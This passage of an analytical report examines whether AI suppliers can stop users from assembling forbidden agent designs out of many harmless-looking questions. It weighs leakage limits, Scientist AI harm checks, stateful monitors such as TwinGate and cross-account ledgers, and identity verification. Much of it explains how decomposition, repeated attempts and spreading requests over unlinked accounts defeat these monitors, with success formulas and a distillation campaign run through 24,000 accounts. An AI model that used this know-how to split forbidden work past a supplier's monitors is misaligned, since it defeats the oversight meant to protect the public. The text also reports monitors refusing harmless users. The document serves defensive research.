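To apply the limit, the supplier needs a list of the forbidden answers and an estimate of the holder's confidence in each. In the experiments, the list came from the multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could read the attacking model's confidence in each option from its output probabilities.

An agent design offers nothing comparable. Thousands of different programs might work as the shop agent, and a holder who becomes confident in any one of them has succeeded. The supplier would have to recognise all of them as forbidden answers, including designs nobody has written yet. It would also have to know what the holder believed at the start, but it can't inspect the holder's mind as the researchers could inspect a model.

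The supplier could at least write down some working designs for a loop around an existing model, but a capable holder gains little from the answers in that case, so limiting the leakage prevents little. The practical experience that goes into training a new agent is hard to list. If an architecture is beyond human understanding, the supplier could calculate the leakage only with the help of a system that already knew the design.

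An error in the estimated leak per answer makes the total wrong by the same factor. If the supplier believes that an answer can leak at most 0.5 bit but the true maximum is 5 bits, answering one question in 500 allows a leak of 0.01 bit per question, or 10 bits over 1,000 questions. That is enough to raise a holder's confidence from about one in a thousand to certainty.

### Yes-or-no answers and short lists

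Shorter answers seem to avoid this difficulty, because a supplier can count bits without knowing what they are about. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss such answers as the extreme version of their low-bandwidth oracle, which may only choose from a list of permitted answers. For a longer list, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only messages shorter than that.

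A dangerous message, in this sense, is one that gets the oracle released. One bit is probably too short to do that, but a holder can still learn from it, because the holder wrote the question and knows what the bit means.

Suppose a design requires 50 choices, and for each choice the holder has a list of 1,048,576 (2^20) options. The holder asks whether the best option is in the first half of the list. The answer leaves 524,288 options, the next leaves 262,144, and after 20 answers one option remains. All 50 choices take 50 × 20 = 1,000 questions. At one question a minute, a person would need about 17 hours, and a program could ask them much faster. If the answers could name the best option directly, the holder would need only 50 questions, so limiting answers to yes or no multiplies the number of questions by 20.

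The calculation assumes that the holder can list the options and describe half of them in a question. This is plausible for software parts, since 20 yes-or-no properties, such as whether the program keeps old notes, distinguish about a million versions. Later choices may depend on earlier ones, which the holder can handle by asking about the earlier ones first. But nobody could list the options for an architecture beyond human understanding. When asking for the best option, the holder must also say what it is best for, which may reveal the project to a filter unless the holder finds an innocent measure of quality.

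A total budget of one bit would stop this holder after a single answer. Restricting the oracle to yes-or-no answers without limiting the number of questions only slows the holder down.

Armstrong and O'Rourke require the low-bandwidth oracle to optimize only for the reward for its current answer, so that it has no incentive to spread an escape over several answers. This condition guards against the oracle but doesn't address the motives of the person who holds it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also recommend that honest users ask questions that break down into small sub-questions, whose answers people can verify separately before moving on. The same method would help a holder with a forbidden project.

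They also describe how to use such an oracle for research. The users give it a list of research projects, fund the one it picks and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. If the list contained methods of training an agent, the holder would learn which one to use, and the comparison would supply the feedback that decomposition needs at this level.

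### Oracles built against their own manipulation

The counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, likewise protects readers from the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the idea by training a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the outcome. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and the oracle predicted 6, investors and customers reacted and the profit became 7.8. The network learned only from predictions that stayed hidden. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not, because it never learned to account for its own influence.

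Such an oracle can still give a holder a lot of information. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that this design does not limit how much the oracle may output, and that users can ask it many questions at once. Automatic scoring is impractical for a whole agent design but easy for questions about ordinary components, such as which of two storage methods will be faster on a given computer.

In 2012, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested asking a confined advanced AI only "safe questions", which are roughly those that people could answer without it, given enough time. The AI saves them work, and because they can check its answers, it has less opportunity to mislead them.

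All ten questions about the shop agent are safe in this sense, because programmers answer such questions every day. The rule would be more effective against designs beyond human understanding, since it excludes any direct question about them. It would also exclude most of what people hope to gain from a very capable oracle. It might not prevent a holder from reaching an unfamiliar design through many small improvements, if people could have found each one themselves.

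### Estimating the probability of harm

A supplier might measure the danger instead of the amount of information. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose doing this with their goal-free Scientist AI. Before another AI's action or answer takes effect, the Scientist AI considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimates the probability that the output violates at least one of them. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the output. A second copy of the Scientist AI can check the first one's answers in the same way.

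With this check, nobody has to list the forbidden designs, which is an advantage over a limit on leakage. The supplier instead describes the harm it wants to avoid, and the check predicts whether an answer makes that harm more likely.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define this check exactly in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The check compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases the answer with the predicted probability if it withholds it, expressing each probability p as log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more. For example, an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 raises the log-odds by about 0.69.

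The safety argument for the Scientist AI covers dangers from the AI itself, such as hidden goals. It excludes deliberate misuse by people and questions designed to defeat the system. So this check, like the oracles of Armstrong and O'Rourke, was not built to stop misuse by the holder. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls around it.

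If the check is used against a holder anyway, it has trouble with rare projects. In the earlier example, ten of a million questions about planning belonged to a forbidden project. Suppose each of those ten answers has a 10% chance of causing harm that would not otherwise occur. If the check cannot tell the ten from the rest, its accurate estimate of the probability of harm from any one answer is one in a million. That is below a limit of 0.0001, so the system releases all the answers.

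Many small probabilities can also add up to a large one. If a check limits the probability for each answer to 0.0001 and the oracle gives 10,000 answers, the limits add up to 1. No probability can exceed 1, so the check guarantees nothing about the total.

| Limit on the probability of harm per answer or action | Number | Guaranteed limit on the total | Total if each is at its limit and the risks are independent |
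|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | None | 93% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | None | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 10,000 | 1% | 1% |

The top row comes from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which tested several checks in a simple simulation. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. One "cheating" check used the true probability of harm for every action. With strict limits, this check prevented nearly all explosions, but with a limit of 0.1 the agent often blew up. The estimates were already perfect, so the problem was that the limit was too high for the number of actions.

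A supplier can set a stricter limit for each answer, as in the bottom row. But an oracle with many users may give a billion answers, and keeping the total below 1% would then require a limit of one in 100 billion for each. Nobody has enough data about such rare events to test whether the estimates are right. Adding up the limits also works only if each estimate accounts for how an answer combines with the others. Checking each switch in the earlier example alone would reveal no danger in either answer.

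The 2026 version can take earlier questions into account, but Bengio and colleagues make this optional. With the history, the check might detect an answer that supplies the last missing part of a design, because the probability of harm would suddenly rise. It would still limit only the increase from each answer. Suppose the odds of harm start at one in a million and the check lets each answer raise them by about 1% (0.01 in log-odds). After 1,000 such answers, the odds are 22,000 times higher and the probability of harm is about 2%. After 2,000, harm is almost certain. To prevent this, the supplier would have to compare each new prediction with the probability of harm before the first answer. Bengio and colleagues instead assume that the check would keep the overall risk acceptable if the predictions were ideal.

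Making the check more cautious brings back the problem of refusing ordinary users. The 2024 paper explains its approach with a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The committee adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member whose theory is still plausible. For a question about storing notes, one such theory might be that the person asking already has the other nine parts of a forbidden agent. A check that counts this theory as plausible also refuses the student, while one that dismisses it answers someone who does have the other nine parts. In the simulation, the most cautious settings rejected almost every action. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems.

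The original Scientist AI has no memory of earlier questions. Bengio and colleagues chose this because an AI that remembers its situation might develop hidden goals. They point out that someone could turn the system into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question, as a holder's program does when it uses the oracle as the model inside its loop. A supplier could give the check a record of past questions and still start the oracle afresh each time.

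## Filters that remember earlier questions

A stateful monitor is a filter that uses earlier questions, accounts or other history as well as the current exchange. In the shop agent example, it might detect that the person asking how to place orders on a supplier's website has already asked about control loops, planning and sending text to a language model. Investigators use such evidence after the event. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic identified the 2025 espionage campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions. A monitor has to make that connection before the oracle gives the last answer the holder needs.

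### What a monitor keeps

A large supplier receives too many questions to show all of them to a judging model each time, so its engineers have to decide what the monitor will keep. One option is for a language model to keep a short summary of the questions so far, judge the next question together with that summary, and then update it. Another is to store the questions that looked most suspicious on their own. A monitor can also keep every question in searchable form and retrieve the earlier ones that seem to have the same aim as the current one.

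A ledger instead records answers. It lists the pieces of known forbidden designs and marks each one the oracle has released. In the invented five-part example, the control loop, planning and the ordering connection together make a working agent. Once the loop and planning are both marked as released, the monitor refuses to release the ordering connection. Until then it can answer everyone, which a filter without memory cannot safely do.

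The filter's effect depends on whose past answers it counts together. If it tracks each account separately, someone with three accounts can collect one piece of the design through each. If it tracks all users together, then after one student has asked about loops and another about planning, it will refuse anyone who asks about the ordering connection.

### One user's most suspicious questions

In their 2025 study of refused biology questions, Brown and colleagues first tried a monitor that checked a user's most recent questions (fewer than 100). It worked well when about half of an attacker's questions were harmful. It failed when the attacker asked many harmless questions between the harmful ones, because the earlier harmful questions were then no longer among those the monitor checked.

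They then kept the 30 questions that a per-query detector had scored as most harmful, however old they were, and a judging model used these to classify the user as harmful or harmless. The simulated users had asked between 10 and 400 questions each. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, so the monitor ranked a harmful user above a harmless one in 86% of pairs. With the trained version of Llama Guard 3, a smaller model, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model seems to have been better at detecting patterns across questions.

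This clearly improves on judging each question alone, but large numbers of harmless questions still raised the rate of false blocks considerably with every judge. The method also assumes that the supplier can link all of a person's questions to that person.

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a lighter approach in 2025, a sequential monitor that follows a conversation as it develops. Liao and colleagues describe such monitors as effective when the whole history is visible within one conversation. They did much worse in *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested a version with a fixed window. It caught a fairly large share of attacks but blocked more than 10% of harmless questions. The test mixed questions from many unidentified users into one stream, so the window would have been full of strangers' questions. The result shows how the monitor performs when it can't track who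 is asking, but it is weak evidence of how well the monitor follows a single conversation.

### Searching everyone's questions for a shared aim

A supplier that cannot tell which accounts belong together can search all users' questions for ones that serve the same aim. The usual tool is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. But questions that serve the same project may be about very different subjects. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets and asks separately about security features, home printing, photographs for online listings and resale sites. An ordinary embedding model would give these questions very different lists of numbers.

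Both teams therefore trained a model on questions from the same project and from different ones, adjusting it until it gave questions from the same project similar numbers. TwinGate groups only questions from forbidden projects, because grouping harmless ones in the same way made the results much worse.

TwinGate checks each new question against earlier ones. First, an ordinary embedding model looks for an earlier question with almost the same meaning. If it finds one, the system repeats the verdict it gave that question. Otherwise, the specially trained model looks for an earlier question with the same forbidden aim, and a single close enough match blocks the new question. A project's opening question normally passes because it has no earlier one to match. On average, the first block came between the second and third questions.

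The test used forbidden aims absent from the training data. TwinGate blocked at least one question in more than 76% of projects with these aims, and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless questions. A rate of 0.2% would still mean 2,000 refusals per million harmless questions. An automated attacker succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, about 9% of the time against TwinGate, and at most 18% of the time when it knew exactly how TwinGate worked.

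These are the most favourable results for any monitor described here. However, the harmless projects in the test had different aims from the forbidden ones, and nothing ensured that they needed the same pieces. The results therefore show that TwinGate can recognise subjects that go with forbidden aims, but not that it can distinguish between two people who ask for the same thing.

Liao and colleagues added a judging model, which reads the new question together with the earlier ones that the search retrieves. An 8-billion-parameter judge detected 52% of the harmful cases with one retrieved question and 74% with five. When the researchers instead gave it five questions known to come from the same project, it detected 77%, so even a perfect search would have left this judge missing almost a quarter of the harmful cases. A larger judge raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful cases.

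They also tested the search among 50,000 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For 95.7% of the test questions, the closest match came from the same project. When the researchers added five similar questions with other aims for each test question, the figure fell to 77.2%. Adding 24 complete projects with other aims instead lowered it only to 91.0%. The main difficulty was similar questions from people with other purposes, more than the number of questions.

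The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues sorts conversations from all accounts into clusters as they arrive. When a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, or a new conversation is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of requests never reach this slower step. The team hid 50 cyber-security attacks, each spread over several accounts, in harmless traffic and compared the monitor with one that checks each conversation separately. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it.

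| Harmless conversations for each attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Memory helped in both settings and stopped attacks earlier. But the monitor caught fewer attacks when more harmless traffic surrounded them. At the lower rate of false blocks, a stream with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones would produce about 400 wrongly blocked conversations. Ten forbidden questions in a million would be a thousand times more diluted than the harder setting. Brown and colleagues say that the method needs fragments that leave repeated, related evidence, and that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still hide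 some of that evidence. The accounts in this test also ran software agents, whose tasks leave more evidence than a series of questions.

### Who asks and who holds the answers

All of these monitors group questions that probably belong together. In their August 2026 study of unlinkable identities, Sun, who also led the work on TwinGate, and colleagues examined what happens when that grouping fails. They distinguish the requests that a service can link, for example through an account or message timing, from the requests whose answers one party pools. These sets can differ because a family may share an account without sharing a project, and one party may collect answers through many accounts.

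The argument about two people with the same question therefore also applies to whole histories of questions. Suppose three accounts ask about the control loop, planning and the ordering connection. The accounts may belong to one person or to three people who have never met. If the questions, times and account details are the same in both cases, any monitor must make the same decisions in both.

Sun and colleagues prove that no signal computed from the same record can reveal who pools the answers, because the result would be the same regardless of who pools them. A more capable judging model, a longer memory or a check of the oracle's draft answers would therefore not help. The supplier needs information from elsewhere, such as reliable evidence of identity.

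Memory is extremely effective when a monitor can identify who pools the answers. The monitor could keep one record for each such party and refuse only the answer that would complete a forbidden task. By the study's definitions, it would stop every attack and make no false blocks.

### From 491 tasks to 91

To measure what monitors can do without that knowledge, Sun and colleagues wrote 500 cyber-security programming tasks and used nine to develop their procedure. Each of the other 491 specified a program with an unauthorised purpose and two to six required outputs. Two commercial models refused all 491 when the researchers asked for the whole program.

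A local model without safeguards played the attacker. It divided each task into one request per output, and a commercial service answered each request once, without seeing the others. A task qualified if the local model could not write the program by itself, every piece of code from the service passed its tests, and the assembled program passed as well. This left 262 tasks, or 53%.

That figure is consistent with the earlier error calculation. The attacker made 2,149 requests, and 1,845 of the answers (86%) passed their tests. If errors were independent, with an average of 4.4 pieces per task, about half of the tasks would have every piece right.

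The researchers then kept only the tasks for which every piece had at least ten working matched benign requests, which left 91 tasks, 365 pieces and 11,393 matched requests. For each piece, they assigned one request to the attacker and the others to unrelated users, and repeated this until every request had been used as the attacker's. This kept a monitor from doing well just by recognising how the attacker writes. They added another 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from WildChat, as background.

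The final set contains only tasks that splitting can solve, so without a monitor the attacker always succeeds. The success rates below measure how much a monitor changes that outcome, not how often somebody could split an arbitrary design. The tasks that failed to qualify show that splitting often fails even for short programs.

### What it costs to stop an attack

For an attacker who asks for each piece once, Sun and colleagues derive the lowest success rate that any monitor can achieve when accounts and wording give no clue to who is the attacker:

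success = 1 − B/D, or zero if B is larger than D.

B is the average number of matched benign requests that the monitor blocks during the attack. Each task has a piece that the fewest ordinary users ask for, and D is the number of requests from those users, added up across all tasks. "Success" is the rate for the task that the monitor protects worst.

If ten ordinary users and the attacker all ask for the same piece of a task, the monitor cannot distinguish the attacker's request from the others. On average, it therefore blocks ten ordinary requests for every one of the attacker's. It can stop a task by blocking one necessary piece, and it blocks the fewest ordinary requests if it chooses the piece least requested by ordinary users. Stopping all tasks with certainty takes D blocks. A monitor that may block only a tenth as many can stop them only a tenth of the time. It does best by making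 one random choice at the start, either to refuse everybody that least-requested piece of every task or to refuse nothing.

With one matched request for each of the 365 pieces, D is 91. Blocking 1% of the matched requests means 3.65 blocks on average, so the attacker still succeeds about 96% of the time (1 − 3.65/91). Reducing success to zero requires 91 blocks, or 24.93% of the matched requests, the same number as withholding one piece per task from everyone. In the full collection of 11,393 requests, D is 1,998, so a 1% limit allows about 114 blocks and the attacker still succeeds 94% of the time.

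If people can try again after a refusal, the formula becomes

success = 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1)β)),

again with a minimum of zero. R is the number of attempts, β is the share of all matched requests that the monitor blocks, repeated ones included, and d is D divided by the number of matched requests before anyone tries again. In the example, d is 91/365, or 0.249. With β at 1% and five attempts, success is about 99%.

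The increase comes from ordinary users who also try again. To stop an attacker with five attempts, the monitor has to refuse all five, and it must treat ordinary users the same way. If it refuses one piece per task to everyone, 91 ordinary users send five requests each, 455 in total, and the other 274 send one each. The monitor then blocks 455 of 729 requests, or 62%, instead of 25%.

But the same 91 people go without an answer in both cases. Sun and colleagues show that if the supplier counts the people who never get an answer, the formula no longer depends on the number of attempts, and a limit of 1% leaves success at 96% however often people try. The difference between 96% and 99% therefore comes from how the supplier counts false blocks, and a supplier might reasonably prefer to count people.

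Repeated attempts also help an attacker however the monitor counts earlier questions, because each refusal gives the attacker information. In a simulation with 3,072 settings, an attacker who always asked in the same manner had a median success rate of 47.2%, while one who adjusted to what the monitor allowed reached 99.4%. The monitor cannot learn in the same way because it gets no feedback on whether a refusal stopped an attacker or a student. However, the simulated monitors stayed fixed while the attacker learned, whereas a real supplier could change its rules from time to time.

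### When the supplier recognises its regular users

In practice, accounts often give a clue about whether a request comes from an attacker, which the formulas ignore. Suppose all the ordinary requests for a certain piece come from one regular customer, while the attacker uses a new account. The monitor chooses one piece per task and refuses the first request for it from any account it has not seen before. The customer is refused once and then served normally, but the attacker asks only once and so does not get the piece.

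In the collection of 11,393 matched requests, this rule stops every attack and blocks about 0.8% of the requests. If every ordinary request also comes from a new account, it blocks 17.5%. A supplier with many recognisable regular users therefore has a useful defence against an attacker who tries only once.

This defence weakens when attackers can try again. If the supplier blocks at most 1% of matched requests, the attackers' success rate rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. This is partly because the 1% limit is strict. By the retry formula, a supplier willing to block 1.6% could still stop every attacker with two attempts, but it would have to block about 11% to stop those with sixteen.

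Most services probably have a mix of regular and new users. Sun and colleagues tried 800 random ways of distributing the ordinary requests among accounts. At a limit of 1%, the median success rate was 80% with one attempt and almost 99% with sixteen. Public collections of conversations don't show which distribution is realistic, because they don't reliably link accounts to people.

### Ten policies under a limit on false blocks

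Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies, including one with no monitor. A policy could block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The researchers set each policy's threshold on one group of tasks and tested it on two others. The "familiar" tasks below resemble those used for training and setting thresholds, while the "new" ones come from 11 families not used for either. The attacker asked for each piece once. All figures are percentages.

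| Policy | Attack success, familiar tasks | Matched requests blocked | Attack success, new tasks | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Word patterns, current request only | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Safety model, current request only | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clusters across accounts | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Running summary | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
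| Retrieved requests and descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Ledger written by a language model | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ledger based on similarity to known pieces | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Error-free ledger shared by all users | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

Every policy either let nearly all attacks through or exceeded the limits. On the new tasks, attack success was at least 99% against the policies that stayed within the limits. In a harder version with many matched requests and a new account for every request, success was at least 99% after one attempt and 100% after two. The monitors did better when matched requests were scarce. With only one matched request for each of the attacker's requests, the running summary held success to 40% after one attempt, but success rose to 84% after five.

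Poorly chosen thresholds explain some of the results in the table. The language model's ledger blocked nothing at its original threshold, but with one chosen for the new tasks, it reduced success to 43% while blocking 25% of matched requests. Even with the best such thresholds, no policy brought success below 96% when it could block at most 1% of matched requests, or below 60% when it could block at most 10%.

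Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for pieces of the design from unrelated questions with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher. But the monitors failed to distinguish the attacker from other people who wanted the same piece. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the new tasks, the median policy blocked the attacker's requests only 1.03 times as often as the matched requests from those people.

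The experiment tells us less about how well engineers could build these monitors. Four of the monitors used the same small judging model, with 2 billion parameters, because a larger one cost too much to run. It read only the first 400 characters of each request, although a typical matched request had more than 6,000. In nearly all the matched requests, those 400 characters contained only background and not the actual question. TwinGate read even less. When the researchers repaired its input, it recognised the pieces better but still had no usable threshold within the limits. The row for clusters comes from an adaptation that used the same small model and blocked nothing at the threshold the researchers chose, so it doesn't refute the results that Brown and colleagues obtained with their own system.

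The error-free ledger avoids these weaknesses because the researchers gave it the exact piece each request would supply. When all users shared one ledger, it still had to block more than a fifth of the matched requests. When each account had its own ledger, no ordinary user was blocked, but every attack that used new accounts was missed. Together with the proofs, these results are the strongest evidence that understanding the questions better would not be enough.

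How much harmless traffic a shared ledger disrupts depends on how many people ask matched questions. In one of the replays, these made up 0.061% of all harmless requests, so blocking a quarter of them affected about 0.016% of harmless traffic. Sun and colleagues warn that this way of counting can understate the disruption a monitor causes. For a rare subject, a supplier might still accept that disruption. But the parts of an agent are among the things programmers ask about most often, so a ledger covering them would affect much more harmless traffic.

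### A project of thousands of questions

Each task in these experiments needed only a few pieces. A serious attempt to train a new agent might take thousands of questions over many months. No study described here tested a project of that length, so what follows is inference.

A monitor that can link a holder's questions can detect a forbidden project more easily as the number of questions grows. Suppose each question is just 1% more likely to be asked in a forbidden project than in ordinary work, and that the questions are independent evidence. After 2,000 questions from one account, the odds that it belongs to a forbidden project have grown by a factor of 1.01^2000, or about 440 million. Even if only one account in a million belongs to such a project, this one almost certainly does. If the holder spreads the same questions over 200 unlinked accounts, each account has only ten questions,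 and its odds rise by only about 10%.

The calculation works only if the holder's questions differ in some way from other people's. But a company building a permitted customer-service agent may ask the same series of questions as a holder with a forbidden agent, so the whole series can look as harmless as each question in it. A complete history of the questions might be enough to enforce a ban on all agents, but if the ban covers only some, the monitor also has to determine what the agent is for.

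Even under a complete ban, a ledger would have trouble with ordinary users. Sun and colleagues assume that no ordinary user collects all the pieces of a forbidden task, which is plausible for a program with an unusual purpose. But a computer-science student might ask all ten questions about the shop agent during a degree without ever connecting a model to a supplier's website. The ledger would have to either block the tenth answer or define the pieces so specifically that it would need a list of designs, and nobody has written that list.

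The other kinds of record have similar trouble with questions about software. A store of suspicious questions works only if some of the questions look suspicious, and those about a control loop or a database seldom do. A search for questions with the same aim becomes less accurate when other people ask similar things for other reasons. Adding five such questions for each test question lowered its accuracy from 96% to 77%, and a question about retrying a failed download may have thousands of similar questions from other people.

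Storage is a smaller obstacle. In the TwinGate tests, one graphics processor held 6 million questions, or 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 questions a second. Three months at that rate would bring almost 8 billion questions. TwinGate worked nearly as well when it kept a quarter of the traffic and merged similar entries, which would reduce the storage needed for three months to a little over 300 processors. A large company could afford that, if the method still works at that size. Liao and colleagues see a more serious problem in the privacy of the people whose questions the supplier would keep.

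A capable holder building a loop around an existing model may need so few answers that the monitor has hardly any history to examine. Training a new agent gives the monitor more evidence, because the later questions concern the holder's own code, measurements and error messages. These details could link questions from different accounts, and if the holder left them out, the answers would fit the project less well. A monitor can therefore make decomposition slower and less reliable even when it never identifies the project.

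A monitor that remembers earlier questions is most likely to detect the agent when the oracle serves as the model inside the agent's loop, because the program's messages resemble each other closely for as long as the agent runs. Clustering could find these messages even across accounts. The monitor would still have to distinguish them from a permitted agent's messages, which arrive in the same steady pattern.

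## Identity checks, authorisation and control over how answers are used

A supplier cannot tell from questions and their history who combines the answers, and needs other evidence to find out. Sun and colleagues list several possible measures, including reliable links between accounts, payment, limits on how much each user may ask, authorisation for a particular purpose and restrictions on the tools people can run. They did not test these measures, and they warn that such measures reduce access and can be evaded.

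### Verified identity and the price of a new account

Identity checks make it harder for the holder to spread questions over several accounts. If every account belongs to a verified person and nobody can have two, a monitor can examine all of that person's questions together. The loss of privacy is large, because the supplier then has a named record of each user's questions, including those about illnesses and debts. People whose documents the supplier doesn't accept lose access.

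A privacy-preserving credential would reduce the loss of privacy from identity checks. An issuer checks the user's passport once and provides a cryptographic token. The token proves to the supplier that the user has only one account, without revealing who the user is. The supplier may still be able to identify the user from their questions.

A supplier can also make new accounts slow or expensive to get. Tech Edition's *OpenAI may soon require a verified ID to access future AI models* describes a check for organisations in which one identity document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Someone who wants 200 unlinked verified organisations would need 200 people at once, or about 40 people each verifying a new one every 90 days for a year. This would stop most individuals, but a company with 5,000 employees has enough people.

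The supplier could respond by treating everyone at a company as one user. Suppose 5,000 engineers each ask ten questions a day, and one question in 10,000 concerns any given part of the shop agent. Each part comes up five times a day on average. If the questions are independent, the company has a 95% chance of asking about all seven parts on any given day. A company-wide ledger would therefore flag a complete agent almost every day at every software firm of that size. Tracking each employee separately would avoid these false alarms but miss an agent that employees assemble by combining their answers.

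A state has a further advantage, because it issues the identity documents.

### What developers' access programmes check

Anthropic and OpenAI both verify users who want help with sensitive cyber-security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated on 6 October 2026, describes three tiers. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Approved users get fewer refusals, and some get access to specialised models.

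| Tier | Who can apply | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity check and a description of the security work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Up to 75 users, background checks and evidence of professional testing |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users, and a review together with the US government |
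| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Individuals need an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their registration details. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's check of individuals includes "know your customer" screening, the kind banks use. Anthropic also requires enrolled users to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

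These programmes have let Anthropic widen access to its strongest models. It first offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and added 150 more in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). By October, every tier of the verification programme included later Mythos models, so even approved individuals could use them.

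Verification also excludes people with legitimate work. Independent researchers cannot apply for the higher Anthropic tiers. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check. OpenAI reports that it removed access from some individual accounts after a fault in its verification process. The owners had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form that it doesn't expect the programme to prevent all misuse. Neither company gives figures in these documents for how much misuse the checks prevent.

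The programmes' main limitation against a split agent design is that they cover only questions the models would otherwise refuse. Anthropic tells users that they don't need verification for everyday secure development. A holder who asks how a program stores notes or retries a failed step never encounters the check. To cover such questions, a supplier would have to verify almost everyone who uses the oracle for programming.

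### Twenty-four thousand accounts

The best public evidence of how a large organisation can spread its questions across many accounts comes from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. All three sought capabilities useful for agents, such as reasoning or tool use. Moonshot's questions also concerned agents that operate a computer.

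This resembles the case of a holder who wants to train a new agent, though the companies used the answers as training examples and did not need to combine them into a written design. The accusations come from a competitor. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, makes similar claims about six companies, but the agencies may have relied partly on the US companies' own data.

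Anthropic identified the campaigns mostly from evidence outside the text of any one question. Some accounts shared payment methods and sent their questions at coordinated times. In Moonshot's case, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The content also helped, because Anthropic received the same kind of prompt tens of thousands of times.

Banning accounts did not end the campaigns, because new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

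A design project would be much harder to notice. The 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 per account, while the earlier example of 2,000 questions spread over 200 accounts averages 10. That project would need less than 1% as many accounts and about one eight-thousandth as many exchanges, and it would not need to repeat the same prompt thousands of times. A shared payment card could still expose it, but an organisation that can manage thousands of accounts can presumably avoid sharing a card across 200.

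### Records shared between suppliers

A holder can also ask one supplier about planning and another about memory. The suppliers could detect this only by sharing records. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, and the other two declined to comment. Anthropic says separately that it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, and that partners helped it identify some of the campaigns.

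Such indicators help suppliers recognise an offender whom one of them has already caught. Detecting a design assembled from several suppliers' answers would require a shared record of who had received which piece. Competing companies would have to exchange their customers' questions, or at least labels for them, which would expose private matters and business plans to far more people. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the distilling companies deliberately spread their requests over several suppliers and use intermediaries that hide information about the user. When a supplier blocks one route, the distilling companies' software automatically switches to another.

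Some answers would never enter the shared record. Most models from Chinese laboratories are open-weight, as Hindustan Times notes, so people can download them and ask questions on their own computers. Someone assembling a design could also buy other people's conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that suppliers may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily but have more trouble with companies that buy such conversations. If the design depends on ordinary questions, other people have probably asked many of them already. An identity check covers the person who asked, who may have no connection with the buyer.

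### Permission for a stated project

A supplier could ask users to state their project and then answer only questions relevant to it. This would limit which questions the holder could ask. For example, someone who had registered a note-taking program would have to explain why it needs to place orders with a wholesaler.

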